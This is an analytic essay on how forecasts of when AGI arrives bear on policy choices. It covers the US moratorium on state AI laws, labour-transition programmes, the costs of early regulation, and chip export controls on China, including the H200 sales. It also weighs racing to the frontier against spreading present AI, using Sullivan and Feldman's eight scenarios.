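In an essay for the *New York Times* that June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to the length of the proposed ban on state AI laws. He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that nobody could say what the world would be like in ten. He did not want fifty sets of rules either, and proposed a national requirement for AI companies to disclose how they test their models and reduce risks. He thought the worst outcome would be to stop the states from acting when Congress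 had no plan of its own.

The length of the ban mattered, judging by forecasts from early the next year. If the probability within each of Kokotajlo's periods is spread evenly, AGI had about a 70% chance of arriving before a ten-year ban ended in mid-2035. On Ord's longer timelines, the chance was a little under 40%. A five-year ban would have cut these figures to about 40% and just under 20%. The real delay could have been about two years longer if a state started drafting a law only when the ban ended. Because the ban applied to enforcement, a state could in theory have passed a law during the ban that took effect the day after it ended, but few legislatures write laws a decade ahead.

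Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could more easily accept the ban's effect on AGI. They would still have had to consider the many state laws about present uses of AI, such as faked sexual images and automated hiring, which matter no matter when AGI arrives. A ban limited to laws on the most advanced models would have suited a belief in long timelines better than the bill's ban did.

Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version of the ban with more exemptions, but Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei's argument about timelines was one of several objections, and many opponents cared more about protecting children, musicians and the powers of the states. The dispute continued, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

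### Which policies can wait for evidence

A legislature could avoid arguing about dates by tying each policy to something it can observe. Sarma and colleagues sort policies this way in their RAND review. Security rules should follow demonstrated capability, such as a model's ability to help design a pathogen, and not wait for commercial release. Support for innovation should run continuously, because research programmes and trained people take years to develop and interrupting support is wasteful. Economic adjustment should follow observed effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages.

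The advice on security relies on a forecast, because governments can respond to a demonstrated capability only if they already have people who can test for it and access to the model before release. Sarma and colleagues therefore tell planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security, since building an evaluation office too soon does far less harm than being caught unprepared. The advice on innovation is sound but incomplete, because a fixed budget still has to be divided between projects that finish in one year and projects that finish in ten.

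The advice on economic adjustment has the biggest gap. Suppose a new benefit takes four years to build. If the government starts when layoffs appear, the first workers laid off will wait four years for it, whether the layoffs begin in 2029 or in 2045. The number of people who lose their jobs before the benefit is ready depends on how fast the layoffs spread, not on when AGI arrives. If AI displaces 1% of workers a year for ten years, 4% will lose their jobs before the benefit is ready, compared with the full 10% if the same layoffs all happen in one year.

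Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits, which follow workers from job to job, need years of legislative and administrative work in advance. Their advice can therefore help governments decide when to start payments, but not when to build the system that makes them.

The effects may also become visible with little warning. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If AI follows the same pattern, employment figures could look healthy for years while firms learn to do without some of their staff, and then worsen within months. A crash in AI investment could even start the recession in which firms cut those jobs.

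In the pandemic, legislators could approve new benefits quickly, but governments had to deliver them with the software and trained staff they already had. In March 2020 the US Congress took only days to agree on extra unemployment benefits. It wanted to replace each worker's lost wages, but many states ran their benefits on computers too old to do the calculation, so everyone got the same extra $600 a week and many people received more than they had earned at work. Britain already had Universal Credit, a single benefit for people with low incomes, which took about 1.8 million new claims in six weeks. Britain had announced Universal Credit in 2010 and planned to finish it by 2017, but was still moving people onto it in 2025.

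RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games in which participants faced severe economic disruption from AI and identified the capabilities, plans and policies they thought a government would need beforehand. Such games are good at exposing missing preparations, but they can't show how likely the disruption is.

Keeping a safety net on standby need not cost much. One proposal, Automation Adjustment Assistance, would offer retraining and other support to workers displaced by AI, starting at about $700 million a year, or roughly $4 for each American worker. At $10,000 a person, it would help 70,000 people a year. If AI displaced 1% of the workforce in a year, about 1.7 million people, helping them all at that rate would cost $17 billion, some 24 times the starting budget. The rule for expanding the programme therefore matters more than its first budget, because much of the benefit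 of building it early is lost if Congress has to vote again before it can grow.

Governments have even less reason to delay programmes that help people today. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers now. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed insurance scheme for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. If such schemes covered anyone who lost a job, officials would not need to prove that AI was the cause, which may be hard when a firm buys AI, loses a customer and lays people off in the same quarter.

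### Economic policies in mild and severe scenarios

Governments also have to choose which policies to build while experts disagree about how AI will affect work. Carnegie Endowment (2026) divides these experts into three camps. The "excited" expect higher productivity to create many new jobs, often in work that people prefer humans to do. The "alarmed" expect AI to take over whole jobs and AI-first companies to force their rivals into layoffs. The "patient" expect errors and the difficulty of reorganising firms to slow any change. If the "patient" camp is right, a labour ministry may still have years to prepare after AGI arrives.

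Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups nine ideas from outside experts by how severe the disruption might be. Four suit nearly all scenarios: grants for training at work, tax relief for employers who retrain staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for power and data centres. Two are for moderate disruption, in which many people lose jobs or wages. These are adjustment assistance and taxes on computing power or on the text that AI generates. The three for fast and severe disruption are a national fund that owns shares in AI, a value-added tax in the United States, and a low-rate tax on business wealth.

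In *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by how much each supports people's welfare, how much it supports their agency, how feasible it is, and how well it holds up across different scenarios. The last criterion is the most useful when AGI's arrival date is uncertain. Ranking Anthropic's nine ideas by that criterion gives a rather different order from Anthropic's own.

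| Policy | If AI displaces few workers | If AI displaces most workers | Holds up in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training grants and tax relief for retraining | Useful | Weak, with few jobs to train for | No |
| Closing corporate tax loopholes | Useful | More useful, as profits replace wages | Yes |
| Faster permits | Useful | Useful | Yes |
| Adjustment assistance | Useful | Too small unless it can grow quickly | Partly |
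| Taxes on compute or AI output | Discourage useful AI | May be among the few large sources of revenue | No |
| National fund holding AI shares | An ordinary investment | Valuable, if bought beforehand | Yes, if started early |
| VAT | Steady revenue | Steadier than taxes on wages | Yes |
| Low-rate tax on business wealth | Modest revenue, hard valuations | More useful | Partly |

Training is the weakest of the policies said to suit nearly every scenario. Sarma and colleagues point out that if AI quickly automates many kinds of office work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time for retraining to help. Training at work is safer than a long college course because the employer knows which skills it needs this year. Even so, two years of training is a poor investment if the job then lasts only three more.

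A value-added tax (VAT) is a stronger option than its place in the severe group suggests. According to Anthropic, 37 of the 38 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development already have a VAT, and none adopted it because of AGI. The main objection is that VAT takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, so it needs to come with higher benefits.

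Some of the policies for the most severe scenarios are among the slowest to set up. In 2006, India's finance minister announced that a national goods and services tax, a form of VAT, would start in 2010, but it started in 2017. Norway created its oil fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. A government planning a fund for AI shares has another reason to start early, because the shares will cost more once everyone can see that AGI is coming. If their price triples, a government that waited gets a third as many for its money. Anthropic's grouping is a reasonable guide to when each policy would become necessary, but a government that used it to decide when to start would begin some of the slowest projects last.

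A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses several AI agents to evaluate 24 policies across scenarios from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labour. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a set level. For example, if the full payment were $12,000 a year and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000, and payments would stop at an income of $24,000. The same rule works whether AI displaces one person in a hundred or half the workforce, so nobody has to predict how many people will be displaced.

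The funding for a negative income tax is less robust. In a country of 100 workers who each earn $50,000 and pay 30% of it in tax, revenue is $1.5 million. If ten lose their jobs and receive $12,000 each, revenue falls to $1.35 million and payments cost $120,000, which leaves 82% of the original revenue for everything else. If fifty lose their jobs, only 10% is left. A negative income tax therefore needs a source of revenue that grows when wages shrink, such as taxes on profits. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) similarly argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour, the economy may grow faster than ever before, and the central difficulty will be sharing the gains.

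Public budgets face the same range of outcomes. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) analyse several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They consider it especially valuable to find "no-regrets" policies, which make sense under all of these combinations. A government can then close loopholes or widen its tax base while people still disagree about AI's future.

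### The cost of regulating too early

Rules that bind AI companies can do damage if they turn out to be unnecessary. They may also set the wrong requirements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses a "systemic risk", and it places extra duties on the developer. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing power, so a later model below the threshold may be as dangerous as a 2024 model above it. The Commission can reduce this problem by changing the threshold without a new law, but only if someone notices in time that it needs changing.

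New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation's *Artificial intelligence A literature review of anticipated economic impacts and regulatory responses* concludes that fixed rules written in advance work poorly for AI, because the harms are new and may be irreversible. It favours staged deployment and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Novelty is a good reason to avoid fixed rules, but irreversibility is at least partly a reason to have them, since a regulator can't learn from a mistake that nobody can undo.

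Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. A bill of $1 million is 10% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $10 million and 0.01% for a company with sales of $10 billion. Sarma and colleagues add that strict rules can hinder defensive uses of AI and hold back models that anyone can download, leaving power with a few large laboratories. Rules may also deter research, and it is impossible to measure how much. New York's $500 million threshold spares small firms, but it also exempts a small laboratory that builds something dangerous.

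These costs depend on the timeline because a rule imposes them every year until it is needed. Suppose a rule costs society $1 billion a year and prevents a $20 billion loss if it is in force when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in two years, the rule saves $18 billion overall. If it arrives in thirty, the rule has cost $10 billion more than it saved. The argument for acting too early rather than too late is therefore strong for an evaluation office, which costs little and is useful anyway, but weaker for a burdensome rule. Sarma and colleagues warn that, taken to extremes, the same argument could justify almost any spending on precautions.

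A sunset clause limits the damage a bad law can do by ending it on a set date unless legislators renew it. But the law may end just when people need it. America's Trade Adjustment Assistance, the model for the proposed scheme for workers displaced by AI, stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had not renewed it. A five-year AI law that began in 2027 would expire in 2032, in the middle of the period when many forecasters expect AGI. Companies might also delay expensive changes in the hope that the law will lapse. A compulsory review, after which the law continues unless legislators repeal it, prevents an accidental lapse but makes a bad law harder to remove.

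Laws can also phase in duties. The Illinois law takes effect a year before the audits begin, which gives auditors time to learn a job that hardly anyone has done. But the most demanding duties usually come last, so if AGI arrives early, only the lightest ones will be in force. A legislature could instead start the audits when models reach a certain level of ability. This would protect better if AGI arrives early, but it depends on people agreeing that models have reached that level.

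The most flexible option is a dormant power, which legislators pass now and leave unused until a minister or regulator activates it. It could let a government halt a dangerous training run, require a wait between one model and the next, or tax computing power. Suppose a dormant version of the invented rule costs 0.1 a year instead of 1, but officials have only a 50% chance of activating it in time. The dormant version is then worth less than the active rule if AGI arrives within about eleven years, and more if AGI arrives later. If the chance of timely activation is 90%, the dormant version is worth more whenever AGI is more than about two years away.

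The value of a legal power held in reserve depends heavily on the people who would use it. An office with only three of its ten posts filled may not recognise when the power is needed, and officials who have never used it may hesitate to do so for the first time against the world's most valuable companies. In March 2020 the British government left the emergency powers in its Civil Contingencies Act unused and instead passed a new law within a week. It could do this because Parliament could still meet and the emergency was obvious. Regular exercises would help, as would naming in advance the person who decides whether to use the power.

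A government might also misuse its power to halt large training runs. An official could threaten a company with a halt to punish it for criticising the government or to favour its rival. Legislators can require a judge's approval, or make each use of the power expire after thirty days unless they vote to extend it. These checks do little harm if AI is improving slowly. But if a company is close to automating its own research, a week spent waiting for a judge could matter, so the law would have to let officials act first and seek approval within days.

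## Why the case for chip export controls depends on the date

Governments can impose export controls much faster than they can build a regulator. The latest US rule on AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day the government published it. The effect on a rival's AI comes later, because the rival keeps the chips it already has. That effect may fade if the rival learns to make its own chips.

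The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions limit Chinese companies' computing power now, but they also give China more reason to build a chip industry that other countries can't cut off. If AGI comes soon, the lost computing power matters more because the new industry won't be ready, but that industry matters more the longer AGI takes. When Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, Rhodium Group's *All In* described the policy as a wager that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China tried to replace American technology faster.

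In this invented example, a country makes 2 units of computing power a year and imports 8. A ban cuts its imports to 2 units a year, all smuggled. The country's own output would grow by 10% a year without the ban, but grows by 20% or 30% a year with it because more money goes to local chip makers. Chips last five years. The table shows how much computing power the country would have from chips acquired since the ban began.

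| Year of the ban | No ban | Ban, local output grows 20% a year | Ban, local output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 52 | 25 | 28 |
| 9 | 58 | 41 | 62 |
| 13 | 66 | 74 | 158 |

For the first five years, the ban cuts the country's new computing power by about half, however strongly its own industry responds. After that, the effect depends on how fast that industry grows. At 30% growth, the country is better off with the ban by year 9, and at 20%, by year 13. A second ban, on chip-making equipment, could push those dates back because the country would still have a reason to build its own industry but would lack the equipment it needs.

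### Too late or futile?

In a 2025 essay, David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, argued that chip policy fails whether AI timelines are short or long. If AI takes off before about 2028, the location of the chips is already settled, because policies to build factories and power stations take most of a decade to have an effect. If AI develops gradually, it will spread everywhere before faster growth gives any country a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, whoever can earn the most from the chips will get them. Manheim compared a ban to a tax, which raises the price without stopping the trade, and thought that countries would gain more from using AI widely than from making the chips.

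He added that a chip a quarter as efficient is still worth using where electricity costs less than a quarter as much, at least for running trained models. This leaves out the price of the chips. Less efficient chips usually do less work too, so the owner must buy more of them, and in Van Nieuwerburgh's American example computing equipment made up about two thirds of the cost of a campus.

One commenter, who works on chip export policy, replied that the argument leaves out the years from 2025 to 2035, when China is unlikely to catch up in chip manufacturing. With ten times China's computing power, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. Controls can also be useful despite leaks. Russia still sold oil under sanctions, but for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the benchmark price.

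Erich Grunewald, who has researched China's chip industry, distinguished between export controls by how soon they take effect. Chips take six to twelve months to buy and install, and a new model takes another six to eighteen months to develop and train. Chip controls introduced in 2025 could therefore affect new Chinese models from 2027, and could affect companies' use of existing models sooner.

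Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect than controls on chips, because they limit the factories that will make later chips. In 2019 China lost access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Grunewald thought the effect on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was apparent by 2023. He estimated that new equipment controls in 2025 would start to affect Chinese AI models around 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software probably take effect later than chip controls but sooner than equipment controls.

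Grunewald expected controls to affect China's computing power well into the 2030s, and perhaps the 2040s. SMEE, founded to make China's own chip-printing machines, still had almost no market share after 23 years. SMIC works around its lack of EUV machines by printing each layer in several passes on older ones, but this is slower, spoils more chips and probably can't produce circuits much more advanced than those Taiwan's TSMC began to mass-produce in 2025.

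Manheim conceded much of this. He accepted that Chinese companies face real restrictions on getting large amounts of computing power, that rented chips are a poorer substitute for owned ones than he had assumed, and that export controls probably matter. He still doubted that building chip factories in the West would matter, and pointed out that an equipment control that starts working in 2030 doesn't help someone who expects AGI by then. He also worried that, if AGI is close, fights over hardware would damage the cooperation countries need to keep AI under control.

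With the same delays, new controls introduced in December 2026 would first affect Chinese models at about the end of 2028 if they covered chips, and the end of 2031 if they covered equipment. The AI Futures Project's forecasters concluded in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Anyone who agrees has little to gain from new controls on chips or equipment, and should care more about keeping the existing ones in force and about cloud access, since a company that rents chips in someone else's data centre can be cut off almost immediately.

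### How large the gap is

The most detailed public count of American and Chinese AI chips is now a year old. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The American chips were also more powerful on average. About 1.9 million of China's were Huawei chips from 2024 and 2025, which implies an output of just under a million a year. The other 2.7 million were Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market.

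CSIS left out smuggled chips because it could not quantify them. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. Smuggling 200,000 chips would add only 4% to China's total, but would be enough for two training clusters as large as the biggest American one CSIS describes.

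Contrary to the simple argument, CSIS argues that the controls will hurt China more later than they do now. China needs only one lab at the frontier, so it can concentrate its chips there. A training run of 100,000 chips, the largest in the United States when CSIS made its estimates, would take about 2% of China's stock, and a run of 500,000 would take 11%. But if a single model needs millions of chips by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends, a run of 3 million would take 65% of what China had in 2025. To keep the largest run at 2% of its stock, China would have to nearly double the stock every year.

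This is a good argument about whether China can train a frontier model at all, but it understates how much a chip shortage would hold China back if AGI is close, because a laboratory also needs chips to run experiments and many copies of its AI researchers. In the longer run, the outcome depends on whether China's chip supply grows faster than the number of chips a frontier model needs. Better methods would reduce that number, and CSIS expects China to look for them.

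CSIS warns policymakers against celebrating early victories in a contest that may have only just begun, because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. It expects China to hide its progress, so the United States might learn of a breakthrough one or two years late. American officials have underestimated China before. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold China at 14 to 16 nanometres.

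### Selling the H200, then tightening the rules

The US has both loosened and tightened its chip export controls since 2025. After a summit with President Xi Jinping that year, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind Blackwell. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications case by case, and it later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

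Few of the H200 chips reached the Chinese mainland. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), China let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

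AsiaOne reported that by then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. The count may be too high, or many of the chips may have come from other sales. If the count is right, the stockpile has about as much raw processing power as four million H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so legally these chips have already arrived, and a new ban would not bring them back.

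The November rule on rented chips is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is roughly 760 H200s, less than 1% of a large training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that expects to buy chips for another decade, but weaker if AGI may arrive before the company's next order.

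Congress is now close to tightening the controls further. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, make businesses track their chips, require licences for remote access and press allies to sell China less chip-making equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Washington could still allow H200 sales case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia and the White House kept a similar measure out of the previous year's bill (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Lawmakers changed their minds partly because prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought from Nvidia, helped to smuggle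 chips to China, which the company denies.

If the bill becomes law this month, its 18-month ban on Blackwell chips will last until about mid-2028. By Grunewald's figures for the delay, chips sold after that would start to affect new Chinese models between mid-2029 and the end of 2030. The ban would therefore matter mainly if AGI arrives this decade, and Congress would have to renew it for it to matter if AGI arrives later.

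### Which reasons assume a date

The main argument for selling chips abroad is that America benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology, as long as American companies get the best chips first and more of them. Huang (2026), whose company Nvidia earns revenue from the sales whenever AGI arrives, made this argument to the Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* without mentioning a date for AGI. But countries take years to become dependent on a supplier, so the argument is much stronger if AGI arrives in 2040 than if it arrives in 2028.

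The strength of the main criticism of the H200 sales also depends on when AGI arrives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the sales give China high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so help it develop better frontier models. That is a serious drawback if AGI arrives by about 2031. By 2040 the chips will be obsolete, and the sales will have hurt American security only if the models trained on those chips gave China a lasting advantage.

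Another argument for selling is that bans push China to make its own chips. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) think American pressure could speed up that shift. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, and China has an interest in persuading Washington that controls backfire. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s is better evidence, and it suggests that China is determined to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. If so, local output in the invented example would grow by 30% a year with or without a ban, and the ban would never leave the country better off. But an American ban on chips that Beijing already keeps out deprives China of little computing power.

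Chips already have military uses, so keeping them from weapons designers, or from state hackers who use AI, makes sense even if AGI never comes. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* lists China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organisations that have found ways round the rules. Weapons designers and hackers need far fewer chips than a frontier AI laboratory, so smugglers can supply them more easily. Tracking individual chips therefore suits this purpose better than limiting China's total, and might also help to verify an international agreement.

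Limits on cloud access are the easiest of these controls to adjust as forecasts change, because a provider can cut off a customer but a seller can't take back a chip. If AGI looks distant, letting Chinese companies rent American chips abroad keeps them dependent on a supply that Washington can later cut off. If AGI may be close, the same arrangement lets them train a frontier model before anyone decides to stop it.

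The table gives the likely effects of controls imposed at the end of 2026.

| Control | Short timelines (to about 2031) | Medium timelines (about 2032 to 2046) | Long timelines (after about 2046) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | China has less computing power for new models from about the end of 2028, and the US lead grows. Little changes if AGI arrives in 2027. | China is short of chips at first, then its own makers grow. The US lead shrinks, faster if the ban itself speeds up their growth. | China probably supplies itself. The United States has lost a market and the power to cut China off. |
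| Equipment | China's models are barely affected. American and allied equipment makers lose sales for little gain in security. | China makes fewer and weaker chips, perhaps well into the 2030s. The US lead lasts longer. | China has probably built its own machines. The United States and its allies may face a new competitor. |
| Cloud access | China loses rented chips within months, and the US lead grows almost at once. | China moves its work to chips it owns. The United States loses customers and some of its leverage. | China is hardly affected. Foreign data centres may have moved to Chinese suppliers. |

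## Racing to the frontier or spreading present AI

A government that can slow a rival with export controls still has to decide how to use its own country's chips, engineers and money. It can try to reach AGI before anyone else, or concentrate on getting existing AI into hospitals, factories and public offices. RAND (2026) treats these as two of five separate races between countries. Progress in one helps the other to some extent, since customers' payments fund research and better models are easier to put to use. But the two also compete for the same chips, electricity and official attention.

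People who want to race to the frontier usually assume that AGI is near and that the first country to build it will keep its lead. People who favour spreading present AI doubt at least one of these assumptions.

The two assumptions are linked. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. An adoption programme adds 0.5% of GDP a year until AGI arrives and makes present systems obsolete. A frontier programme gets the country to AGI first, and the lead is worth 2% of GDP a year for as long as it lasts. The frontier programme is worth more only if the lead lasts more than a quarter as long as the wait for AGI. The lead would therefore have to last more than six months if AGI is two years away, and more than five years if it is twenty years away.

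Past leads have been fairly short. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three. In the example, a four-year lead would justify the frontier programme if AGI came within sixteen years, but a three-month lead would justify it only if AGI came within one year.

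However, a three-month gap may matter more than it used to. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, three months bring as much improvement as six used to. If AI also takes over the research, the leader could pull further ahead each month. The case for racing relies heavily on this possibility, and some of its strongest advocates have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China.

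### Eight possible worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) offer a way to make such assumptions explicit. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers, which together give eight possible worlds. Will progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", excellent at some things, poor at others and eventually stalling for a while? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing to the frontier, or does it plan to imitate American advances and sell them cheaply?

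| World | Progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and use it responsibly |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up while building defences against AI attacks |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
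| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Entrench a comfortable lead and share the gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

World 1 is the most dangerous for the United States. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and emergency powers over industry. It would have to choose between a single project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner. It would tighten chip controls as far as it could enforce them and protect models and data centres against theft and sabotage. It would also need to talk to China about the risk of losing control of AI, because both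 countries would be developing it quickly. If the United States succeeded first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from following.

In World 8, AI resembles earlier technologies. Investors are reluctant to pay for huge training runs whose results rivals can copy, and because China is not racing, the government has less reason to pay instead. Investment follows customer demand, and models that anyone can download probably dominate. Sullivan and Feldman compare this world to the contest over 5G mobile networks, in which deployment and scale mattered most. Washington's task is to make trusted American and allied systems the usual choice for industry worldwide before China offers a cheap alternative.

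A policy that suits World 1 could be a serious mistake in World 8, and vice versa. A Manhattan Project in World 8 would gain a lead that lasted only until others copied the technology, but the government could stop funding it. Publishing the best models makes sense in World 8, but in World 1 it could irreversibly give a rival or a terrorist group the most powerful technology. A difference in a single answer can also change which policy is best. If China is not racing but everything else is as in World 1, the United States is in World 2 and can slow down for safety.

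Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think is most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. They give no probabilities, and the three answers can affect one another. For example, export controls can make copying harder, and China may start to race if it expects superintelligence.

### What dates add to the eight worlds

The framework covers what kind of progress to expect, but not when. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan called transformative AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" that policy had to allow for, though he was not certain it would arrive even by 2030. Adding dates changes the framework in at least three ways.

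A country may pass through several worlds in turn. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, the years until about 2040 may look like a bounded world. The United States would then need World 8's adoption policies first and the ability to switch to World 1's later. A government that decided in 2030 that AI was permanently bounded, and gave up its research laboratories and security staff, would be poorly prepared when progress resumed.

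World 1 also calls for different measures at different dates. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a Manhattan Project can't wait for new transmission lines or chip factories. It can pool existing computing power, move guards and security specialists into the laboratories, and agree on who is in charge. If superintelligence arrives in 2045, the project has to sustain emergency spending through four or five presidential terms and replace its chips every few years. By then China will probably make its own advanced chips, so breakthroughs that were hard to copy in 2028 may be easy to copy.

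AGI and superintelligence are different events. A system could do most office work as well as people by 2028 and then improve little for a decade. In this bounded world with short AGI timelines, governments would have urgent reasons to adopt AI and help displaced workers, but much less reason to start a Manhattan Project.

### The case against chasing AGI

In September 2025, a month after GPT-5 was released, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn argued in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* that Washington was too interested in AGI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe the contest with China as a marathon. They warn that the United States could keep producing the most advanced models and still fall behind countries that use AI better. They compare AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which took decades of further invention to become useful and which no country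 monopolised. Germany invented the modern engine in 1876, but the American company Ford came to dominate the early car market because it was better at production.

Their argument combined a claim about adoption with a forecast that superintelligence was probably not imminent and that competition would more likely last a generation than a few years. They said the best models still had many of the faults of 2022 models, including shallow reasoning, no long-term memory and no ability to keep learning. This was a reasonable assessment of GPT-5, and Greenblatt also found that progress in 2025 had fallen short of the fastest forecasts.

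The forecast has since become less plausible. AI now solves major mathematical problems, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans respond to each solution by asking whether AGI is close. Several forecasters also moved their predicted dates earlier after METR's November report. The narrowest version of the forecast has not been refuted, because superintelligence has not arrived, but governments can no longer assume that they have a generation before it does.

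The claim about adoption doesn't depend on the forecast. The Federal Reserve staff paper found that most American firms still used AI lightly or not at all in 2026. Sullivan, who took early AGI more seriously than Horowitz and Kahn did, also thought the United States was ahead at the frontier but behind in using AI for national security. He admitted using AI tools much less as national security adviser than he did afterwards.

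It is harder to show that pursuing AGI slows adoption. Most of the money for frontier AI is private. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American companies invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Horowitz and Kahn propose training officials to use AI, updating government data systems and giving universities more computing power, none of which would take much away from frontier laboratories. They also accept that spending on research and electricity helps both AGI development and adoption. The two goals compete more directly for chips and for senior officials' time.

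Some of these steps are worth taking even if AGI arrives in 2028. A tax office with well-organised records, staff who can check an AI system's work and quick purchasing rules can use a better model as soon as one appears, while an office that spends three years building a system around one 2026 model may have to start again. Horowitz and Kahn cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilots never reached production, often because the AI was hard to fit into existing operations or did not suit the problem. Making AI easier to fit into existing operations would help with any later model, and a country that had not done this could build AGI first and still be slow to benefit.

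### China's AI Plus programme

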